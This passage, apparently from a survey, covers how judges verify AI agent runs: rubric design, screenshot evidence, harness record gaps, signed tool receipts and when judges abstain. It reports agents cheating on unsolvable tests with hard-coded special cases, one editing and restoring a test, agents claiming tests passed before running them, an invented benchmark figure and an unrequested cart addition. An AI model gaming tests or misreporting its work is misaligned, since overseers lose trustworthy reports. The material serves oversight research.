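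### Writing the rubric before seeing the run

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences came from how the criterion was interpreted, not from what the evidence showed. For example, one criterion required a report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The report gave "May 22" without the year, which the annotators accepted and Sauron rejected.

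A better rubric might settle a dispute like this, but better evidence can't. Rosset and colleagues estimate that rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in their Universal Verifier's agreement with people. They found several recurring faults in rubrics written by language models.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric asks for something the user didn't | The user wants a concert and songs by its performers, but the rubric also requires ticket prices and web links | Base every criterion on the request |
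| One mistake costs marks twice | The agent picks the wrong band member, then also loses marks for reporting that person's net worth | Grade each step on the information the agent had by then |
| A criterion doesn't apply | The rubric requires a seat price when no direct flight exists | Count the criterion only if its condition holds |
| The rubric fits the agent's work | The model writes requirements that it can see the agent has met | Write the rubric from the request alone |

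In the concert example, the agent scored 5 out of 9 under the old rubric and failed. Without the three invented requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed, although its work was the same.

The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before it sees the run. After seeing the run, it can drop criteria whose conditions don't hold and add penalties for unforeseeable side effects. In one run, for example, the user only wanted to compare delivery options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the shopping cart.

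### Matching screenshots to criteria

Next, the Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones per criterion. A screenshot of a filter set early in the run can therefore be evidence for one criterion, and a screenshot of the final page for another.

The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first using only the text of the agent's actions and then adding the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. For example, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but a screenshot of the research paper showed 2.8%.

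The result has two parts. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

A process score of at least 0.8 counts as a pass. The outcome score is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from buying, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A developer needs both scores, because the outcome score alone wouldn't distinguish this agent from one that chose the wrong product.

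### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared outcome verdicts on two sets of web tasks. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106.

| Judge | Kappa, own set | False positive rate, own set | Kappa, Browserbase set | False positive rate, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |
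| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it also failed about a third of the successful runs in both sets.

Both sets favour the Universal Verifier. The researchers used their own set while developing it, so its results there may not carry over to new tasks. For the Browserbase set, the table uses labels that the annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons. Its kappa was only 0.39 against the labels they had given beforehand. Its false positive rate was still low, at 5%, but it marked as failures 62% of the runs that the annotators had originally labelled successful.

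Seeing the verifier's reasoning led annotators to change 34 individual outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted the Porsche an agent chose as the cheapest that met the user's requirements, then noticed a cheaper one in the search results after reading the verifier's explanation. In other cases, annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier. The researchers conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this is true only of the labels annotators gave after seeing its verdicts. Before that, annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, while the verifier agreed with them at 0.39.

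The researchers also attribute the improvement over older judges to the verifier's design rather than its model, but the results on their own dataset only partly support this.

| Judge design | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with GPT-5.2 | False positive rate with GPT-4o | False positive rate with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 0.43 | 45% | 10% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 0.64 | 36% | 1% |

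The new design raised kappa more than the newer model did, but the model accounted for most of the drop in false positives. The Universal Verifier still passed more than a third of failed runs when it used GPT-4o. A team that wants few false positives needs both a good design and a capable model.

### Looking for evidence the record lacks

Sauron and the Universal Verifier work mainly from records of the agent's run. But screenshots may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, VeriCUA-4B, to look for evidence of such changes on the computer after the agent stops. The model is unrelated to Google's VeriCUA, which a later section covers.

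VeriCUA-4B is a judge with four billion parameters that works with a second model, the probe. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It fails the run if any check is violated and passes it only if every check is satisfied. If the run neither passes nor fails, the judge sends the unresolved checks to the probe, which operates the computer and returns its findings with screenshots. The probe can do this twice, with up to 15 steps each time.

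The wording of a check can determine whether the probe finds anything. In one test, the question was whether the agent had disabled Presenter Console, a presentation feature. VeriCUA-4B's check named the setting and the menu that contained it, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Another judge's check named only the setting, and the probe took nine steps without finding it.

The researchers trained the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. They could inspect each finished run only once during training, because the probe's actions may change the computer and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same state. The judge therefore learned from one attempt per run, with these rewards:

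| Final verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the judge's chance of being right without the probe and q its chance with it, assuming that it always reaches a verdict. Under these rewards, the expected reward is p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7 without the probe and 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 with it. The judge should therefore use the probe when q > 1.7p − 0.4. Even if the probe always led to the right answer, it would raise the expected reward only when p is below about 0.82.

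The table shows how often several judges agreed with programs that checked the true result. VAGEN is an earlier judge that also inspects the live environment, and it used the same 4-billion-parameter model here.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA-4B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Same model and method, without training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
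| GPT-5.4, same method, with example checks | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| VAGEN | 65.3% | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |

Training helped most on desktop tasks, the only kind used in training, but even there VeriCUA-4B scored about the same as GPT-5.4, which scored 81.9% without the examples. VeriCUA-4B's higher average comes from the mobile and web tasks, though it still disagreed with the program on more than a third of web runs. The probe also used about half as many tokens with VeriCUA-4B.

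On desktop tasks, VeriCUA-4B agreed with the program 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% when it could use the probe twice to gather live evidence. The size of the probe hardly mattered, since one with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 35 billion, and the harder part was deciding what to look for.

The researchers then used VeriCUA-4B's verdicts as rewards to train another agent. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. On tasks involving several applications, which it hadn't trained on, the share rose from 17.6% to 23.0%. This second gain is four tasks out of 74, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

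### What can still go wrong

A judge can check every claim correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the rubric is bad. In the concert example, the judge could prove that the agent had omitted the ticket price and fail the agent for it, even though the user never wanted the price. People should therefore review a sample of rubrics as well as a sample of verdicts.

Models can also misread images. The Universal Verifier gives screenshots priority over the agent's account, so if it misreads a price, it may reject a correct report. VeriCUA-4B is similarly vulnerable to errors by its probe, because the judge is prompted to accept the probe's assessment of each check unless an image clearly contradicts it. That assessment is another model's claim, and only the screenshot is attested evidence. The probe could also change the state it is meant to inspect, because VeriCUA-4B forbids edits only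 in the probe's instructions, whereas the finish gate in *StateAct* blocks them.

Careful checking costs more than a single model call. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier made about 65 calls. Sauron cost about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 8 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Luna, however, its F1 was 0.91 instead of 0.96, and it passed 63 unmet criteria instead of 21. A team could use the cheaper model for routine monitoring and keep the stronger one for cases where a wrong pass would do serious harm.

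The results for all three systems come from their own developers, who also chose the comparisons and adapted the competing judges to the tests. Sauron's main test used one agent and a private set of personal assistant tasks, and its developers haven't tested it against an agent trained to exploit its mistakes. A team considering any of these judges should first try it on its own agents' runs, with labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

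## Where the record comes from and what is lost before the judge reads it

A false or incomplete record can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In the hotel run, only entry 7 of the transcript shows that the hotel had not yet confirmed the cancellation. If the software that saved the transcript had dropped that entry, the judge would see a call to the cancellation tool and then the agent's statement that it had cancelled the booking, with no sign that anything was missing.

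The provenance of a piece of evidence is where it came from, who could have written or altered it, and what was lost before it reached the judge. Most transcripts come from the harness, the software that runs the agent by passing messages between the model and its tools.

| Source | Who writes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final report | The agent | The agent |
| Logs and files in the agent's workspace | The agent, or programs it runs | The agent |
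| A transcript that the host keeps outside the workspace | The harness | Whoever runs the harness |
| Another party's log, such as a mail gateway's | That party | That party |
| The environment's current state | The agent, other users and the system itself | Anyone with access, often including the agent |

A test log in the workspace could be text that the agent typed, like the hotel agent's saved note, and a judge needs the tool calls to tell. The environment's current state may not show who caused it. If the judge looks up booking H-318 and finds it cancelled, that is good evidence of its status now, but the hotel might have cancelled it.

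A judge is only as reliable as the transcript it reads, so the host should store the transcript where the agent cannot edit it. Faults in the harness can still corrupt it.

### Gaps in the harness's record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then ran five harnesses on 14 tasks while a separate program logged the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed.

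This second log exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so their absence would make little difference to a judge of the final outcome, but a judge checking whether the agent had tried something forbidden could miss the attempt.

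The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with the second log and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader with only the record could not have known which records were misleading.

Signing the record does not ensure that the harness wrote it accurately. A hash chain stores a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so anyone can detect later edits. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it leave out or invent a message in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

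*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the same limit with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's validly signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person who shares the account, so an auditor cannot yet reach a verdict on it. One proven exception would refute the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any exception, and the agent's log can't provide that.

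Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second one to check it against. Dai and colleagues gave three models the harness's records, each with two outside items (the failing test's output before the run and the final code changes), and asked what had gone wrong. The models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they misjudged what evidence their answers relied on. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled about 96% of its citations as relying on something other than the agent's own words, but only 41% did. The other two models overstated this share by 18 and 46 percentage points.

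The researchers also made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked whether each copy had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

A program that compared each record with the second log did much better. On new runs, with its rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so longer runs may cause problems that did not appear in this test.

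The second log has to cover the environment as well as the model's messages. If the harness gives the model a false test result, the message log will contain the same false result. In 11 runs set up this way, the environment log captured the test process's exit code, which revealed the failure each time.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The requirement applies from December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

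### What a signed tool receipt contains

A tool receipt is a short signed record of one tool call. In the system that Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes, the harness runs the tool, writes the receipt and gives the model only the receipt's number and the tool's output. The model never has the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen. The call to the hotel's cancellation tool might produce this one:

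| Field | Hotel example | What a judge can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | r-204 | Whether a receipt that the agent cites exists |
| Tool name | Cancel booking | Which tool the agent called |
| Hash of the input | Fingerprint of the request to cancel H-318 | Whether a stored copy of the request is the one the agent sent |
| Hash of the output | Fingerprint of "request received, awaiting the hotel's confirmation" | Whether a stored copy of the result is the one the tool returned |
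| Result count | 1 | Whether the agent reported the right number of results |
| Extracted facts | Booking H-318, status pending | Names, dates and amounts in the agent's report |
| Time and duration | 2:05 p.m., 0.15 seconds | Whether the call came before the 6 p.m. deadline |
| Signature | A code computed with a secret key | Whether someone without the key changed a signed field |

In Basu's published formula, the signature covers only the receipt number, the tool name, both hashes and the time. It leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although the paper's text describes the count as protected. A judge can instead count the results in the stored output, whose hash is signed, but only if the harness kept that output, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't reproduce the text.

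Basu's receipts use HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks signatures. Anyone who can check a receipt can therefore also forge one, and the company running the agent holds the key. The receipts are adequate when the worry is that the model invents tool calls, but they give a customer no protection against a dishonest company.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call, which is the booking system in the hotel example, should sign the receipt instead. The receipt would contain an agent identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was denied. The service would sign with a private key and publish the matching public key, so that others could check the signature but not forge it.

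This arrangement is stronger, but it is still a proposal. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts and that a service could collude with the company running the agent. A call the agent never made also leaves no receipt. If an agent claims to have searched a customer's records and there is no receipt, a judge can conclude that the search did not happen only if every such search is known to produce one.

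### What a receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that a particular call returned a particular output, provided the signer is honest and has kept the key safe. It doesn't prove that the output was true. If the booking system wrongly listed H-318 as cancelled, the receipt for that lookup would still be valid.

A receipt also does not prove that the agent drew the right conclusion. The hotel agent could attach a genuine receipt for its cancellation call to its false statement that the booking is cancelled.

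Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested these two questions separately. They damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by changing a quotation or reordering events, and their program rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They also wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to look supported, and the program's simple wording check accepted every one.

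That wording check passes a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. It would pass "the hotel has confirmed the cancellation" when the source reads "the hotel has not confirmed the cancellation", because the source contains every word of the claim. A stricter check that looks for conflicts between claim and source still passed about 7% of unsupported claims in a test of 384 pairs.

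A genuine source can also be attached to the wrong claim. The hotel agent might cite a real confirmation from a different booking. When Hu and colleagues moved claims between receipts, a system that stored citations and execution logs separately detected only 18% of the swaps. Detection rose to 99% with their own receipts, which tie each claim to its exact source passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. These results assume an honest recorder, so they don't address gaps in the harness's own record.

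Basu reports that receipts caught 91% of false claims in 1,200 scripted responses and raised false alarms on 4% of 600 clean ones. The system caught only 82% of cases where an agent presented an inference as a tool result, partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. The errors were artificial, and real agents may make subtler ones.

### What a judge and a record each caught

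A judge can still be used when the record is complete. *Truthgate* compared an LLM judge with fixed rules on programming tasks that no correct solution could pass, because one visible test contradicted the task's specification. Any agent that passed must have cheated. The agents did this by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer for the one input in the faulty test.

The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 was also the judge. Each agent worked in a sealed environment while the host kept a signed log of its tool calls, compared its files before and after each run, and counted its attempts to use the network. The comparison covered 55 cheats and 202 honest passes on solvable versions of the tasks.

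| Detector | Cheats caught (of 55) | Honest passes flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the full record | 55 | 5 |
| Judge with only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| Judge with the report and a list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Fixed rules over the host's record | 27 | 5 |

The rules checked for signs such as edited tests, network use, and test values copied into the solution. They missed special cases that avoided copying, such as code that returned a fixed answer whenever every input was zero. A judge could recognise the purpose of such code, which is hard to express as a rule. Some flags on honest passes were reasonable, since all five from the rules marked real attempts to use the network and three of the judge's came from a task with a faulty test.

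The judge got a perfect score from the final report alone because it only had to recognise an admission. After each run, the harness asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and the agents admitted the special case in all 55 reports. During the runs, before that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text, so a judge that relied on their unprompted narration would have had very little text to assess.

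Other agents may be less candid. The request invited disclosure, and these agents had no apparent incentive to hide anything.

The host's record also contained events that the judge did not flag. In a separate set of 40 runs, the host recorded one network attempt that appeared in no transcript, probably an automatic update check. In five other runs, the agent had not yet run the tests when it wrote a report claiming that they passed. It corrected the report after they failed, and the final files contained only the corrected version.

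In three runs from the main experiments, Sonnet changed the faulty test, ran it and then restored the original. Comparing the files before and after each run would not reveal the change. None of these edits was serious, but they show why a harness should record the agent's steps as well as the final files.

*Truthgate* used a single benchmark of short programming problems, and its agents and judge all came from one model family. The agents cheated in only one way. The results don't show that a judge would catch every cheat in longer projects, or that a judge from another family would do as well.

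### The same run with less detail

Even an honest, complete transcript may not reach the judge in full. A harness may merge several tool calls into one step, pass part of the job to a second agent and record only what that agent returns, or compact a long history. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how such changes affect verdicts.

Seven models judged finished runs from four benchmarks, which cover correct steps, safety, preferences between two runs, and resistance to malicious instructions. Each model judged each run in full, then with part of it hidden, then with the hidden part restored. The runs themselves never changed. "Verification transport" is the study's term for a verdict's ability to survive these changes in what the judge sees. The table counts only verdicts that were correct on the full run.

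| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | Became no verdict | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps merged | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% | 87.9% |
| Delegated work hidden | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Earlier history compacted | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 79.8% |

Restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts overall, but it also lost 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct without it. Compaction probably did less damage because it left recent events visible, including the last tool call and its result.

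Missing detail explains only part of the loss. In a follow-up with two of the models on two benchmarks, the researchers asked again without restoring anything, and 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts came back, so some of the original losses must have been ordinary inconsistency. Restoring only the names of the tools and actions, in order, recovered 34% to 54%, well short of the 74% to 83% recovered by restoring everything, including the inputs and results.

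In the same follow-up, hiding only about a quarter of the evidence in the selected part of a run eliminated 17% to 24% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and benchmark. Hiding three-quarters eliminated 21% to 31%.

In the experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden part with a marker, so the judge could see that something was missing. When a real harness compacts a transcript, it often replaces old messages with a written summary, which may look complete when it isn't. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. If a hotel guest had said "cancel only if it's free" and the summary dropped that condition, a judge might pass an agent that incurred a fee.

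### Four ways of judging an incomplete record

Sheshanarayana and Goli also compared four judging protocols:

- **Direct:** the judge reads the record and gives a verdict.
- **Evidence-based:** the judge first decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient, and abstains if it isn't.
- **Detail-seeking:** the judge can ask to see one hidden part of the run before deciding.
- **Deliberative:** a second model call reviews the evidence-based verdict, using the same evidence, and keeps or changes it.

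The first two results columns below show what happened to correct verdicts when the harness merged steps. The last column covers all three kinds of hiding on the two benchmarks with clear passes and fails. It gives the share of bad runs that the judge rejected when it saw the whole run but passed when part was hidden.

| Protocol | Became wrong | Became no verdict | Rejected runs later passed |
|---|---|---|---|
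| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Evidence-based | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Detail-seeking | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Deliberative | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

Direct judging lost the fewest correct verdicts in total, but this overstates its robustness. The total was low because direct judging rarely changed a correct pass into a fail (6.6%). It passed two in five of the bad runs it had previously caught, and it almost always gave a verdict, even when the decisive evidence was missing.

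The evidence-based judge lost about twice as many correct verdicts when steps were merged, mostly by giving no verdict. This is often the better outcome for a team that can send undecided runs to a person, since an abstention at least signals that something is missing.

The prompts explain part of the difference. The evidence-based and deliberative prompts told the judge to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The direct prompt described only passes and fails, and the detail-seeking prompt forbade abstention. The direct judge might have abstained more often if its prompt had explicitly allowed it.

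The detail-seeking judge, which could request hidden detail, did so in 37% of cases. It passed fewer bad runs than the direct judge, but it also changed twice as many correct passes into fails (13.1%).

Reviewing a verdict again without more evidence mostly did harm. When part of the run was hidden, the second review overturned 28.5% of the correct verdicts and corrected only 8.7% of the rest. A team with money for a second call would do better to spend it on retrieving the missing steps.

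The comparison has two weaknesses. Each protocol's losses are measured as a share of the verdicts it got right on the full runs, so the protocols were tested on partly different sets of runs. The judges were also mostly small or open models, and stronger ones may handle gaps better.

### What a harness should keep

A harness can shorten the history it sends to the agent without deleting the original. Shah and Kathrotia recommend writing a short record whenever information moves, such as when the harness compacts the history or hands work to another agent. Each record identifies what went in and what came out, and points to the full content stored elsewhere.

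They tested this on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a planted fault such as a lost constraint or a reused approval. Checks over these records caught 98% of the faults, compared with 17% using only a log of tool calls. The researchers designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so the gap would probably be smaller for faults they had not anticipated.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes a similar approach to test environments. Its harness logs every tool call, resource access, message between components and state change, and takes a snapshot of the environment before and after the run.

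Together, these studies suggest the following list.

| What to keep | Why a later judge needs it |
|---|---|
| The original request, later corrections and the rules in force | A summary may drop a condition, and rules may change after the run |
| Every model reply, including those the harness refused | A refused reply may contain an attempted action |
| Every tool call with its full input, raw output, errors and time | Tool names alone recover few lost verdicts |
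| The full history alongside any compacted version | The judge can check what the summary left out |
| For delegated work, the instructions, the second agent's full transcript and its result | The result alone doesn't show how the second agent reached it |
| Original screenshots | The page may have changed, so nobody can take them again |
| The state before and after the run, and changes in between | An agent may change a file and then restore it |
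| The writer of each item, and a hash stored out of the agent's reach | The judge can tell a system's record from the agent's note and detect later edits |
| A log from a party that doesn't run the agent, for consequential actions | It can reveal actions missing from the harness's record |

A thousand of the short records, at about half a kilobyte each, take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full content they point to. Screenshots take up most of the space, and a run with a thousand of them can need hundreds of megabytes or more. A team could keep everything for runs that involve payments or deletions and only cropped or compressed images for the rest.

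Keeping more of the record also means holding more personal data. Zhao recommends that an independent log contain only the fields needed to settle a claim, with limits on who can read it and for how long. A harness can replace sensitive text with a hash in widely shared records, but it must store the original securely for as long as anyone may need to judge the run.

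## When a judge should decline to give a verdict

A judge abstains when it returns no verdict on a run or on one of its requirements. In the hotel run, the last tool result shows a cancellation request that the hotel hasn't confirmed. That result doesn't show whether the cancellation succeeded. A judge that has to answer pass or fail must guess, and nobody reading the verdict can tell that it guessed.

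### Four reasons to abstain

Each reason for abstaining calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence is missing | The record ends before the hotel replies | Seek evidence, such as the booking's current status |
| Evidence conflicts | The booking system lists H-318 as cancelled, but the hotel still expects the guest | Judge again, with both sources and their times |
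| The task is ambiguous | The customer has two bookings and asks to cancel "my booking" | Repair the task, then grade its runs again |
| The judge failed | The call to the judge model timed out | Run the judge again |

If evidence is missing, the judge needs another source, and if none exists, the run stays undecided.

Some conflicts disappear once the judge checks when each source recorded its information. If the booking system listed H-318 as active at 2 p.m. and cancelled at 5 p.m., both entries can be true. If two sources disagree about the same moment, the judge has to work out which is more reliable on that point, and a person may have to settle it.

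More evidence doesn't help when a task is ambiguous, because the dispute is over what the agent had to do. Somebody has to decide what counts as success and regrade every run of that task, so that agents tested earlier are held to the same standard. If the task is a customer's request, the company can't rewrite it, but it can decide how judges should interpret similar requests.

A judge can also ignore the ambiguous part of a request. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks whether computer-use agents finished their tasks and acted safely. If a user asks an agent to rename a file and handle any permission issues, SCOUT checks only the new name. This stops the judge from inventing a standard, but the agent can pass without handling the permission issues. If the whole request is vague, SCOUT has nothing to check but must still answer success or failure.

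A judge failure is not evidence about the agent's performance. In some of their experiments, Sun and colleagues counted an unreadable reply from a comparison judge as a failed run, which penalized the agent for the judge's formatting error. It is better to repeat the call a few times and record a judge error if the replies are still unreadable.

The judge should record its reason for every abstention. If a hundred runs are undecided because the booking system was down, fixing that system may settle all of them.

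### Unproven success and proven failure

A run with no proof of success or failure should be recorded separately from one that is known to have failed. Neither should pass, but they call for different actions. For example, if nobody knows whether booking H-318 is cancelled, the travel site should check. If a later lookup shows that the booking is still active, the site should correct what the agent told the customer.

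*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much counting missing evidence as failure can distort results. The researchers ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. Some requirements concern safety and check whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. In 711 of the 53,100 runs, the agent failed every requirement, which the researchers treat as a sign that it left no files. For 170 of 362 safety requirements, the only recorded failures came from these runs. When an agent produces nothing, it hasn't leaked a user's private information, and the run gives no evidence of whether it would have.

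These runs also affected comparisons between harnesses. Agents in the Claude Code harness failed a safety requirement in 17.5% of runs, compared with 14.5% in Codex. Without the runs that left no files, the rates were 14.7% and 14.3%.

A judge's abstention is different from an agent's refusal. If an agent declines a refund that company policy forbids, its refusal is part of the run, and the judge can still pass the run, fail it or abstain. A shared label can confuse the two. In *LOWAGENT*, "N/A" is the correct answer to an impossible task, so a team that also wrote "N/A" for a missing verdict would mix correct answers with ungraded runs.

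### VeriCUA's three-way rules

Google's VeriCUA, the judge that inspects the machine after the agent has stopped, has explicit rules for abstaining. It first looks at the application and writes a list of requirements. Each is either hard, meaning that the task fails without it, or soft, meaning that it is only an extra check. VeriCUA then gathers evidence and gives each requirement one of three statuses. These are the rules when it can inspect the live machine:

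| Status | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Met | One attested observation of something stored, such as a file or database record |
| Unmet | Two separate checks that both contradict the requirement |
| Unknown | Anything less |

If any hard requirement is unmet, the run fails. If all of them are met, it succeeds. In every other case VeriCUA abstains.

A screenshot can support a finding but can't confirm it alone, because what is on screen may not have been saved. VeriCUA requires two checks that contradict success before a judge can return "unmet", because a judge can easily look in the wrong place. It also treats a file search that finds nothing as weak evidence.

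Suppose a user asks an agent to save a note called "Groceries" that reads "milk and eggs". The two hard requirements are that the note exists and that it has the right text. The folder isn't a requirement, because the user didn't name one, but VeriCUA may need to find the folder to check the note.

| What VeriCUA finds | Note exists | Text is right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved file with the right name and text | Met | Met | Success |
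| Only the agent's message that it saved the note | Unknown | Unknown | Abstain |
| The right text in an open editor, but no saved copy yet | Unknown | Unknown | Abstain |
| A saved file that reads "milk", with no second check | Met | Unknown | Abstain |
| A saved file and a database record that both read "milk" | Met | Unmet | Fail |
| A folder listing and a database query that both lack the note | Unmet | Unmet | Fail |

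In the fourth row, VeriCUA has read a file with the wrong text, but caution is still reasonable because the file could be an old draft. A second check would show whether the app holds a newer version.

VeriCUA can also make several passes over the same saved machine state. It keeps a verdict from one pass if another abstains, but it abstains if one pass returns success and another returns failure. Such a conflict could arise if one pass finds the finished note while another finds two old copies that read "milk".

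Sun and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote that treated abstentions as failures. Over three passes, their rule wrongly failed two successful runs, while the majority vote wrongly failed about 20. But if two passes abstain and the third is wrong, their rule returns the wrong verdict.

The rules differ for recorded runs, where VeriCUA can't inspect the machine. It searches the recording up to three times and counts a requirement as met only if every completed search finds support for it. If the run is still unresolved, VeriCUA uses a quick verdict it made before the searches. It therefore always gives a verdict, although unresolved requirements stay marked as unknown.

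### How the undecided runs turned out

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on live machines with the benchmarks AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with two judges that always give a verdict. One reads the final screenshot and replies in one word. The other writes a checking program for the task and runs it once. VeriCUA and both of these judges used Gemini 3 Flash.

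| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge: accuracy | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Program-writing judge: accuracy | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy, with abstentions as failures | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| VeriCUA: coverage | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA: accuracy on decided runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

Coverage is the share of runs that received a verdict. The third row is the fairest comparison because it includes every run. In one AndroidWorld case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The other two judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

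The agent failed 76.3% of the ScienceBoard tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 76.3% of the time. Of the other judges, the screenshot judge was right less often than that, and the program-writing judge only slightly more often.

The published figures also reveal how many of the undecided runs were failures. When abstentions count as failures, an abstention is correct only if the run really failed. If f is the share of undecided runs that failed, then:

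overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on decided runs + (1 − coverage) × f

For AndroidWorld, 0.905 = 0.82 × 0.951 + 0.18 × f, so f is about 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.47 for OSWorld and 0.74 for ScienceBoard. The table compares these shares with the overall failure rates and with VeriCUA's "fail" verdicts, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
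|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided runs that had failed | 70% | 47% | 74% |
| All runs that had failed | 55% | 56% | 76% |
| "Fail" verdicts that were right | 100% | 97% | 97% |

A "fail" verdict from VeriCUA was almost always right, but an abstention was a poor indicator of failure. On ScienceBoard, undecided runs failed about as often as runs in general. On OSWorld, they failed less often than runs in general, and more than half succeeded. The failure rate among undecided runs was higher on AndroidWorld, but this is weak evidence because there were only 13 such runs, of which about 9 failed.

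Treating undecided runs as successes would also have been a mistake. VeriCUA wrongly passed 28 OSWorld runs, and it would have wrongly passed about 37 more under this policy.

VeriCUA's passes were less reliable than its fails. Its passes were right 91% of the time on AndroidWorld, 80% on OSWorld and 77% on ScienceBoard. Part of the problem is the benchmark, since Sun and colleagues estimate that OSWorld's checks were wrong on 18 of the 28 disputed passes. VeriCUA's rules may also contribute, because one confirming observation is enough to count a requirement as met.

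### A new source helps more than another pass

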